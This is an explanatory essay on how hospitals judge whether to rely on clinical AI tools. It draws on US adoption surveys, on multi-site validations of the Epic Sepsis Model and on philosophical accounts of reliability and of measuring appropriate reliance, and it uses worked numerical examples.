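# Shared standards for appropriate reliance on AI in healthcare institutions

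## How hospitals decide to rely on AI, and where they differ

A clinical AI tool is software that uses machine learning (statistical patterns learned from past data) to inform or carry out part of a patient's care. Some tools estimate a patient's risk of becoming seriously ill, others flag scans that need urgent review, and newer ones write text. Relying on such a tool means letting its output affect what one believes or does. A nurse who checks on a patient because of an alert relies on the tool, and so does a doctor who signs a drafted note after a quick glance. Hospitals differ considerably in how much proof they want before they allow staff to rely on a tool. Some accept a vendor's test results as enough to start with, while others want to see the tool work on their own patients first.

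Most national figures on the subject come from the United States, where the American Hospital Association (AHA), the main body representing hospitals, runs a yearly survey on information technology.

### The tools and the people responsible for them

Risk scores have the longest history. A program reads data in the electronic health record (EHR) and calculates a score for each patient. Many programs have an alert threshold, a score above which they prompt staff to act. These programs commonly predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), falls on the ward and readmission after discharge. In 2025, 70% of US hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks or course of illness, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026).

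The AHA's latest questionnaire (AHA, 2026) gives as examples of image readers an algorithm that flags head CT scans with bleeding inside the skull and one that flags chest X-rays with a collapsed lung. Richwine and colleagues found that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret images, and that most of those hospitals bought or built the tool separately from their EHR system.

Hospitals most commonly use language models, the technology behind chatbots, for ambient documentation, in which software records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note; 73% of hospitals had it in 2025. About a third used AI to draft discharge summaries. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a model that a European university hospital built into its record system. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with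 it, mostly to look things up and to help with documentation. Roughly half of US physicians use OpenEvidence, a free language model product that answers clinical questions directly, according to surveys cited in KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026). The categories overlap. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, for example, generative tools draft radiology reports, which physicians then review, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *27% of health systems pay for commercial AI licenses*.

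Several groups usually share responsibility for checking these tools. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (September 2025), reported that 66% of hospitals with predictive AI had a dedicated committee or task force accountable for evaluating it. Department leaders were accountable at 60% and IT staff at 41%, and three-quarters of hospitals named more than one party. Some hospitals scrutinize riskier uses more closely. University Hospitals in Cleveland is sorting proposals into tiers so that low-risk uses can move quickly, according to its chief information officer in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026*. Others rule out some uses altogether, as technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere told Bruce (2026) in *The AI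 tools health systems still won’t deploy*. In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible AI use, according to HIT Consultant (2026).

The committee rarely built the model it is judging. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI had models from their EHR developer, 52% had models from third parties and 50% had some of their own. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% in 2023 to nearly 17% in 2024. A hospital that doesn't know who developed a model will have trouble even asking for the original test results.

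Some AI use also bypasses the committee. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, a study of practicing nurses, contrasts the tools inside record systems, which hospitals select and manage, with general-purpose chatbots, which individual clinicians can open on their own. More than 80% of the 1,692 physicians who answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* used AI professionally. But only 27% of 355 doctors and nurses polled in March 2026 said their organization had a published policy on generative AI, according to TechTarget's *Survey*. Some of the others may have a policy they don't know about, but such a policy can hardly guide what they do.

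### How to measure whether a tool is right

Suppose a sepsis tool scores 1,000 patients, of whom 50 go on to develop sepsis. The numbers here are made up.

| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gave an alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Tool gave no alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first two figures while nurses on the ward find that about seven in ten alerts are false.

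Positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 10 patients in 1,000 developed sepsis, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the tool would catch 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alerts would be right. The same tool can therefore be right much more often at one hospital than at another when it raises an alert.

All three figures assume a particular alert threshold. Lowering it catches more of the sick patients but also causes more false alarms. To describe a tool across all thresholds, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the tool gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every patient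 who developed sepsis scored higher than every patient who did not. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, so a tool with an AUROC of 0.85 would put about 40,000 of them in the right order.

The AUROC measures only how well a tool ranks patients by risk. *Calibration* is how closely the predicted risks match the rates at which patients develop the condition. If a well-calibrated tool gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 of them develop it. If a programming change halved every score, the ranking would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. But patients with a true risk of 20% would be given a score of 10%, and if the hospital kept its old alert threshold, many alerts would stop.

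These measures suit a tool that gives a score or a yes-or-no flag but work poorly for drafted text. When the AHA first asked hospitals about evaluating generative tools, in its questionnaire (AHA, 2025), its example of accuracy was "usefulness of generated text", which is a matter of judgment, unlike a count of missed sepsis cases. Averages can also mislead. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and found that good average quality could occur alongside consequential errors and a lot of checking work for staff.

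For tools that answer clinical questions, exam scores are one substitute. Researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin gave 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to two specialized products and three general-purpose models. OpenEvidence got 89.6% right and UpToDate Expert AI 88.4%, while the best general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 97.4%, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The general models also did better on 100 real queries from physicians, which twelve clinicians judged without knowing which tool had answered. Newer models have since replaced the general ones. The specialized products' vendors do not publish how they built them, which will probably matter for longer than the scores. A hospital that wants to know how good these products are therefore has to test them or find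 someone who has.

### What hospitals report about their own checking

Chang and colleagues, who work in the federal office for health technology policy, used the AHA survey to measure both adoption and evaluation. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI integrated with their EHR, up from 66% a year earlier. Use was far more common among hospitals in multi-hospital systems (86%) than among independent hospitals (37%). The difference by record system was about as large, with 90% of the market leader's customers using predictive AI compared with 50% of other hospitals.

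The AHA also asked hospitals what share of these models they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system. The answers below are percentages of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024.

| Type of evaluation | Any models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias (for example, more false alarms for one racial group) | 74% | 57% | 21% |
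| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Subtracting the other responses leaves only about 3% of hospitals that said they had evaluated no models for accuracy. Hospitals differ mainly in how many of their models they test, and in whether the person completing the survey knows how many were tested. Testing was also more common among health system members, 76% of which had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. The gap has grown since the previous year, when the figures were 66% and 44%.

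*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that about 47% of hospitals with predictive models applied all three kinds of evaluation to most or all of those models, and almost a third applied none that widely. Everson and colleagues find this worrying because tools may perform worse in practice than in early studies, and they cite a 2021 external test of a widely used sepsis model as one reason for concern.

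These percentages may be inaccurate for several reasons. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. Huang and colleagues found that the hospitals that did not respond were more often small, rural and independent, the same kinds that tend to use less AI. Both research teams gave extra weight to responses from under-represented kinds of hospitals, but this corrects only for traits they could observe. One person answered for each hospital, and nobody audited the answers.

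The wording of the question also leaves room for interpretation. Because it asks about "your hospital or health system", a hospital can answer yes if only a sister hospital tested the tool. The accuracy question does not specify whether the test came before or after staff began to use the tool, or what result would have counted as a failure. Hospitals also mean different things by "validation". In interviews with 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026, some used the word for making sure that a workflow functions, and others for tracking accuracy, bias and safety over time, according to TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*. Of the organizations with third-party tools, 92% said that they evaluated them, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated environment for doing so. The sample is tiny, but it gives some reason to think that the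 hospitals in the national survey's 82% did very different amounts of work.

Richwine and colleagues, using the newer 2025 national survey (2,203 hospitals analyzed, 55% response rate), found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI. Generative AI, at 77%, had overtaken predictive AI, at 69%. Counting only tools integrated with the EHR, generative AI use nearly doubled, from 31.5% of hospitals in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The 69% for predictive AI isn't directly comparable with the earlier 71% because it includes tools outside the EHR. The figure for integrated tools alone was 57%, but the apparent fall may not be real, since the AHA had changed its question and the researchers treated "don't know" answers differently. TechTarget's *Does private equity ownership impact hospital AI adoption?* reports much lower numbers from a separate 2024 AHA survey, in which about a third of nonprofit hospitals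 used AI. The ranking of hospital types seems more trustworthy than any single percentage.

The 2024 results are still the most informative about how hospitals evaluate AI tools. The AHA asked about local testing of generative tools in 2025, but Richwine and colleagues did not report the answers, so there is the least evidence about how hospitals check the fastest-growing kind of tool.

### Hospital A and Hospital B

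Suppose a vendor offers the same sepsis tool to two hospitals. Both receive the same results from testing the tool elsewhere, where it had the 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the table above.

Hospital A switches the alerts on within weeks. Its committee reasons that the vendor has tested the tool on far more patients than A could, and that delay also harms patients. Staff must report failures, and A will withdraw the tool if local evidence counts against it. Hospital B runs a six-month silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the tool's output, and compares the scores with what happens to its patients. Its committee reasons that results from other hospitals may not hold for B's patients and records. B treats the tool as unproven until the trial succeeds.

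A and B differ in their *default presumption*, which is what an institution assumes about a tool before it has local evidence. This presumption determines who bears the burden of proof. Either one can turn out badly. If the tool works as the file indicates, B's patients go six months without a warning that might have helped some of them. If it catches far fewer cases locally, A's staff may be reassured by the lack of an alert for patients who are becoming ill.

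Real hospitals show traces of both attitudes. Becker's Hospital Review notes that some paused or limited generative tools after the tools produced inaccurate information, which is how A expects to learn. Survey data also show some sign of B's caution. Everson and colleagues looked at hospitals that either had generative AI in 2024 or planned to have it within a year. Hospitals that did all three kinds of evaluation on their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to have generative AI already than hospitals that did only one. The association is modest, and it does not show that careful testing causes delay. Hospitals that did no evaluation were also slower, perhaps because they lacked the means to evaluate models or adopt generative AI.

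Lack of resources probably explains much of the difference between hospitals nationally. Eleven of the 27 leaders interviewed in 2026 named shortages of money, time, staff or other resources as a main obstacle to their AI plans. A hospital that skips local testing because it has no analyst agrees with Hospital B and would run the trial if it could. Hospital A, by contrast, could afford a trial but believes the vendor's evidence makes one unnecessary.

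The disagreement between hospitals A and B raises a philosophical question and a practical one. The philosophical question is whether *epistemic relativism* applies here. This is the view that a belief is justified only relative to some system of assumptions and that there is no neutral way to rank rival systems. On that view, each hospital is right by its own assumptions, and no evidence or argument could show either that it should change. The practical question is what a common standard would have to specify for both hospitals to be able to accept it, starting with what counts as a case of sepsis, how much local testing is enough, and who must act when the tool and the clinician disagree.

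## What it means for an AI tool to be reliable

Hospitals A and B disagree about whether a sepsis tool is reliable enough to switch on. A tool's reliability is how often its output is right. That depends on the task, the patients, the definition of the condition, the alert threshold and the workflow around the tool, such as how soon staff take blood samples and how often alerts repeat. A claim that a tool is reliable is therefore incomplete without these details.

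Doctors know that a drug treats a disease only at certain doses and in certain patients, and much of the work of clinical trials goes into finding those limits. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, propose that developers of machine learning tools document the equivalent limits, which they call the *boundaries of reliability*, including who should use the tool, on what hardware, and with what kind of data. Evidence from the setting where developers built a tool then applies to a new setting only as far as the two are alike. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) similarly defines a reliable process as one that usually gives adequate results across the kinds of cases in which people use it for a given task.

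It can be easy to misidentify the task a tool is reliable for. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a well-known model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as unlikely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals had treated these patients so aggressively. The model was right about patients who get that treatment, but using it to decide who needs the treatment would have been dangerous.

### One sepsis model at four health systems

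The Epic Sepsis Model gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released version 2 in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it across 227,091 encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits) at four US health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. They used one definition of sepsis throughout and found, for each site, the cutoff score that caught 60% of cases.

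| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

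The row of scores probably matters most to a hospital about to start using the tool. Emory could set its threshold at 37 and catch 60% of its cases, but Michigan would have to lower its threshold to 14 to catch the same share. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold, it would miss more patients than it expected.

Some of the variation seems to come from where sepsis begins. About 72% of Emory's cases and 60% of MetroHealth's started in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% at OHSU. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than ones that develop during a complicated hospital stay. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern within a single organization, Mass General Brigham. For predicting sepsis within eight hours of each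 score, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where almost everyone is very ill and ranking patients by risk is harder. A single judgment of reliability for a whole hospital can therefore be too coarse.

All four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had *fine-tuned* the model before launch, adjusting its parameters using records of their own past patients. They were therefore running four related models, and even so, large differences remained. The study can't show how the model performs without fine-tuning. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version at three Boston-area hospitals and got an AUROC of 0.86, which is within the range in the table. But they calculated it somewhat differently, so this is weak evidence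 that tuning makes little difference.

The last row of the table also affects how to read the 60%. Epic advises customers to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour without a result. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases caught from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Excluding them is defensible, since hardly any time remained for a warning, but an emergency department that wants to know how much of its sepsis the tool will catch needs the lower figure. The size of the drop depends partly on how fast the hospital can draw and process blood, which has nothing to do with the algorithm.

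### Counting alerts instead of patients

The positive predictive values in the table count each encounter once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can alert staff repeatedly during one encounter. Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold as a separate alert. Depending on the site, one in every 21 to 35 alerts was followed by sepsis within 12 hours, and one in every 24 to 69 within four hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would substantially reduce the total, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

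Tuttle and colleagues found an even larger gap. They analyzed the same scores for the same patients in three ways:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One score per hospitalization | 0.86 |
| Every hour, asking whether sepsis follows within eight hours | 0.62 |
| The same, with alerts muted for eight hours after each one | 0.53 |

The last figure is barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that an early false alarm in a patient who later develops sepsis can mute a well-timed alert. They also argue that the 0.86 overstates performance. Patients without sepsis typically left within five hours, so they had few chances to set off a false alarm, and the method ignored false alarms that came long before a patient developed sepsis.

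The model's AUROC depends partly on how researchers assess it, so 0.62 should not be treated as its true value. Wong and colleagues also assessed every prediction and got between 0.75 and 0.85 with a 12-hour limit. Local tuning and the way the two teams combined predictions from different times in a stay may each explain part of the difference. A hospital that plans to interrupt nurses with each alert should ask for results by alert, while results by hospitalization are more useful to one that plans to put patients on a watchlist.

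### How much prevalence explains

As the made-up example of 1,000 patients showed, a smaller share of alerts is right where a condition is rarer. The formula, in which prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

A sepsis tool might have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90. If 7% of patients have sepsis, among 1,000 patients the tool catches 42 of the 70 who have it and raises 93 false alarms, so about 31% of its alerts are right. If only 2% have sepsis, it catches 12 of 20 and raises 98 false alarms, so about 11% of its alerts are right.

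A tool's sensitivity and specificity, like the prevalence of the condition, can differ between hospitals, as the four health systems show. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, yet a smaller share of Michigan's alerts were right (13% compared with 20%) because MetroHealth had a much higher specificity. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been right. A hospital that calculates its positive predictive value from its own prevalence and the vendor's sensitivity and specificity therefore gets only a first estimate, which may be poor.

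### What counts as a case of sepsis

No single test proves that a patient has sepsis, so researchers apply a definition to the medical record. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 in a silent trial and compared the same scores, from the same 198,494 encounters, with three commonly used definitions. The positive predictive values below are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

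| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model's AUROC is highest under SEP-1, but its positive predictive value (the share of its alerts that are correct) is higher under Sepsis-3, partly because Sepsis-3 counts more than twice as many cases. Using SEP-1 alone, someone could accurately quote the AUROC to praise the tool or the positive predictive value to criticize it.

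All of these definitions are imperfect. The version of Sepsis-3 that Wong and colleagues applied counts a patient as a sepsis case only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If the tool correctly flagged a patient whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated, the analysis would record a false alarm. The definition may also produce errors in the tool's favor. Clinicians at all four sites could see the alerts, and an alert might prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make the patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues were somewhat reassured because sepsis rates did not change after the launch.

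### Version 1 and its reputation

Much of the model's poor reputation comes from version 1, which Epic released in 2018. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three outside studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. The studies used different alert thresholds, and chance explained almost none of the variation in their results (the heterogeneity index was 99.7%), so the combined figure is a poor guide to how the model performs at any particular hospital.

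Dutta and colleagues list AUROCs from some of the individual studies: 0.63 in the 2021 external test that worried Everson and colleagues, 0.83 in a study that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, and 0.62 in a third study. The third result fell to 0.47 when the study counted only scores from before treatment began. One likely reason for the drop is that version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection.

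Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model is clearly better than version 1. Wong and colleagues calculated both versions' scores for the same patients, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When they counted only the scores from before a clinician first showed suspicion of sepsis, for example by ordering a culture, version 2's AUROC dropped only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The early studies therefore don't apply to version 2, but they remain relevant because more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using version 1 in August 2025. A claim that the Epic Sepsis Model is unreliable needs to specify the version, among other things.

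### Relational but not relativist

Reliability is relational, meaning that it holds between a tool and a set of circumstances, but it is still objective. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at about 95°C in Denver, and people in both places can agree on both figures. In the same way, analysts from Emory and Michigan could each use Michigan's records to check whether a score of 14 catches 60% of Sepsis-3 cases there, and they would get the same answer. Wong and colleagues relied on this when they had each site run a standard analysis on its own data and then compared the results.

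Many disputes about whether a tool is reliable disappear once both sides say what they mean. Suppose Hospital A says that a sepsis tool works and Hospital B says that it doesn't, but A uses it in the emergency department and B has tried it in intensive care. They may both be right, because a tool can work in one setting and not in another.

Epistemic relativism would require the two hospitals to assess the same tool, task, patients, definition, threshold and workflow on the same evidence and still reach opposite conclusions, with no neutral way to choose between them. The variation in the sepsis studies, however large, is not an example of this.

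Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that one can assess the reliability of beliefs based on a computer system only by considering the people involved and the ethical stakes, and that responsible assessment depends on who is making it. This need not imply relativism. Two doctors may reasonably believe different things about a tool if one has seen only the vendor's brochure and the other has seen the tool fail a local test. But the first doctor should reconsider on seeing the test, and both can recognize that.

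The distinction doesn't rule out relativism entirely. A hospital can't learn from the data which definition of sepsis to care about, how many false alarms are worth one caught case, or what to presume before it has any local results. A and B disagree about the last of these.

### Believing a tool that nobody can see inside

Hospitals usually can't see how a model arrives at its scores, and with complex models even the developers may be unable to follow the computation. Philosophers call such tools *opaque*. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that doctors can still be justified in believing an opaque tool's output. They defend *computational reliabilism*, which holds that a person can be justified in believing a computer system's output if the system reliably gives right answers. In their example, if a program that calculates chemotherapy doses usually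 gets the dose right, staff can be justified in believing its answer even though nobody can explain how it got there.

Staff then need grounds for thinking that the program is reliable, and Durán and Jongsma look for these outside the algorithm. Their starting point is *Grounds for trust* (2019), in which Durán and Formanek set out four *reliability indicators* for computer simulations:

- verification and validation, which compare results with known solutions and with real data
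- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on some arbitrary feature of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

Durán and Jongsma argue that requiring an explanation of how a tool works does not solve the problem of whether to trust it, because the software that produces the explanation is itself an algorithm, often an opaque one. A hospital would then need grounds for trusting the explanation too. They do accept transparency as one indicator among several.

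Durán later argues, in *Beyond transparency* (2025), that accuracy isn't enough either. The paper discusses a 2016 program that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with an AUROC of 0.95. Nothing in the study of crime supports the idea that a face reveals criminality, so Durán denies that the result justified believing that anyone was a criminal. The indicators now include how well a tool fits established science and whether other people have tested and debated it.

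Durán also accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. The example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched, or nearly matched, local doctors' judgments. This example is weaker than the sepsis studies because agreement with local doctors is a debatable reference standard. Some of the mismatch could reflect different treatment customs rather than errors. Still, the example shows that computational reliabilism is compatible with a relational definition of reliability.

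Critics commonly object that the indicators are too vague to use. Ganapini (2021), in a summary of *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* published under the same title, calls them "still quite unclear". The theory's defenders concede much of this. Durán and Formanek said they could not measure how much reliability each indicator confers. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, added that their list was incomplete and had no fixed ranking. Four years later, Durán still could not fully say which indicators are relevant, how much each should count, or what to do when they conflict.

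This is a serious gap for a hospital. Suppose that a vendor's validation looks good, hundreds of hospitals use the tool and sepsis specialists approve of its design, but a small local test goes badly. Hospital A could cite most of the indicators to justify keeping the tool on, and Hospital B could cite the local test to justify switching it off. Computational reliabilism explains why both hospitals' evidence is relevant, but not which evidence should count for more. Version 1 offers some guidance, because hundreds of hospitals had installed it and outside tests still found that it performed poorly. Wide adoption is weak evidence unless some of those hospitals measured how well the tool worked and reported the results.

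Perhaps no general theory could supply the weights, since they depend on the case. Ratti and Zuchowski's approach, which they describe as compatible with Durán's, is more useful here because it gives a hospital specific conditions to compare. For the Epic model, a hospital can ask whether its laboratory returns blood counts within an hour, whether most of its sepsis begins in the emergency department, and whether it defines sepsis as Epic did when training the model. Ratti and Zuchowski offer their list as examples and don't claim it is complete.

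Opacity also makes such comparisons harder, because if nobody knows which features of the data drive a score, nobody can be sure which differences between hospitals matter. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it may keep a tool from working in new places or lead clinicians and machines to make worse decisions together. Ratti and Zuchowski mention systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that had learned to recognize differences in how patients were positioned. Such a system could pass every test at hospitals whose images shared the same quirks and fail elsewhere. Hospital B therefore has good reason to want results from its own patients, especially if the tool is opaque.

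Doctors can believe a tool's output and still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis. Given the same prediction, some doctors would start antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could accept that the algorithm is reliable and say they were putting the baby's safety first.

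## What counts as appropriate reliance, and how it is measured

Even a reliable tool helps patients only if staff respond to it well. A nurse can ignore a correct sepsis alert, and a doctor can drop a correct diagnosis because the software disagreed. *Appropriate reliance* means following a tool when doing so improves the decision and overriding it otherwise. In most experiments, *over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice.

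Reliance is a behavior that researchers can observe, while trust is an attitude. People can rely on advice without trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

A hospital cannot measure reliance just by counting how often its clinicians' decisions match the tool's output, because the clinicians may have reached the same answers without it. Average accuracy can also mislead, since someone who always copies a tool that is right 90% of the time will be right 90% of the time while repeating every one of its mistakes.

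### Answering before and after the advice

Schemmer and colleagues ask for two answers. A person judges the case alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. Only cases in which the first answer differs from the advice count. When the two match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. The researchers then calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to the correct advice ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

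relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept the correct answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

In a made-up example, two doctors, Lind and Moss, check the same 100 scans for a fracture. They give the same first answers and are right on 75 scans. The AI is also right on 75, but not the same 75.

| First answer | AI's advice | Scans | Lind switches | Moss switches |
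|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Both doctors end up agreeing with the AI on 80 scans, the 60 on which they agreed from the start and the 20 on which they switched. But Lind's relative AI reliance is 90% (18 of 20), and so is her relative self-reliance (she kept 18 of 20 correct answers). Both of Moss's rates are 50%, which is what he would average by tossing a coin at every disagreement. Lind finishes with 91 correct answers and Moss with 75, the same number he had before seeing the advice.

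A doctor who copied the AI every time would also get 75 right, with a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of zero. A doctor who always ignored it would get 75 right too, with the two rates reversed, so accuracy alone is not enough to tell them apart.

Real doctors can do much worse than Lind. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15 years of experience, assessed images of skin lesions. When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they changed their answer in only 10.0% of cases (139 of 1,384). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 85.6% (487 of 569).

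The second figure means that they gave up a correct answer in 14.4% of those cases, a larger share than the 10.0% in which they gave up a wrong one. They seem to have been reluctant to change their answers at all, rather than good at telling when they should. On the study's overall measure, reliance was very slightly stronger for correct advice than for wrong advice. Accuracy rose by only about 1% with the AI's help.

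The rates also depend on which cases researchers choose. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was right on only half of them. When the AI's advice came without explanations, participants' relative AI reliance was 29.6% and their relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Sticking with their own first answers was not a bad strategy, because those answers were right slightly more often than the AI, even though the rates look like serious under-reliance.

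Merging the rates into one score can hide what has changed, because if a tool is usually right, people can raise the score just by following it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice from AI that combines several kinds of data, explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. Yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and there was no evidence that they got better at telling good advice from bad.

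*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reports that researchers have not agreed on a standard set of measures. Of the 22 experiments it reviews, 20 tested novices, so most of this research is a weak guide to how doctors behave.

### When good advice turns out to be wrong

Schemmer and colleagues' rates are based on outcomes, so a clinician who follows wrong advice scores badly even if following it was sensible. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the outcome happens to be unlucky. They also imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same prediction, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, relying on the AI was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the two applications apart.

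Fok and Weld prefer to judge a person's strategy rather than the outcome. They call reliance appropriate when a person follows an AI that can be *expected* to do better than the person would. For example, someone who is right 60% of the time and is unsure of an answer should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and a rare error by the AI does not make that a bad decision.

The best strategy for relying on an AI depends on what the person knows. If a doctor knows only that the AI is right more often overall than they are, the best strategy is to follow it every time. Schemmer and colleagues point out that the same holds if the AI's errors are random. Knowing more about the case allows a better strategy. In Fok and Weld's example, experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to go wrong there. Someone who knows that a tool rarely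 raises false alarms can accept its positive findings and double-check only the negative ones.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put a similar idea into mathematical form. They define a person's *reliance level* as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own:

reliance level = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

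The appropriate level of reliance is that of an ideally rational decision-maker, who knows how likely each answer is to be right given everything visible in the case and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. Relying more than this is over-reliance, and relying less is under-reliance. Because the definition uses payoffs, it can reflect that missing a fracture may be worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

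The right level of reliance is not enough by itself. Suppose that 20 of the 40 scans on which Lind and Moss disagreed with the AI were sharp and 20 were blurred. The AI was right on 19 of the sharp scans but only one of the blurred ones, and the doctors were right on the rest. A rational decision-maker who knew this and cared equally about both kinds of error would follow the AI on the sharp scans and overrule it on the blurred ones. That is a reliance level of 50%, and it would produce 93 right answers.

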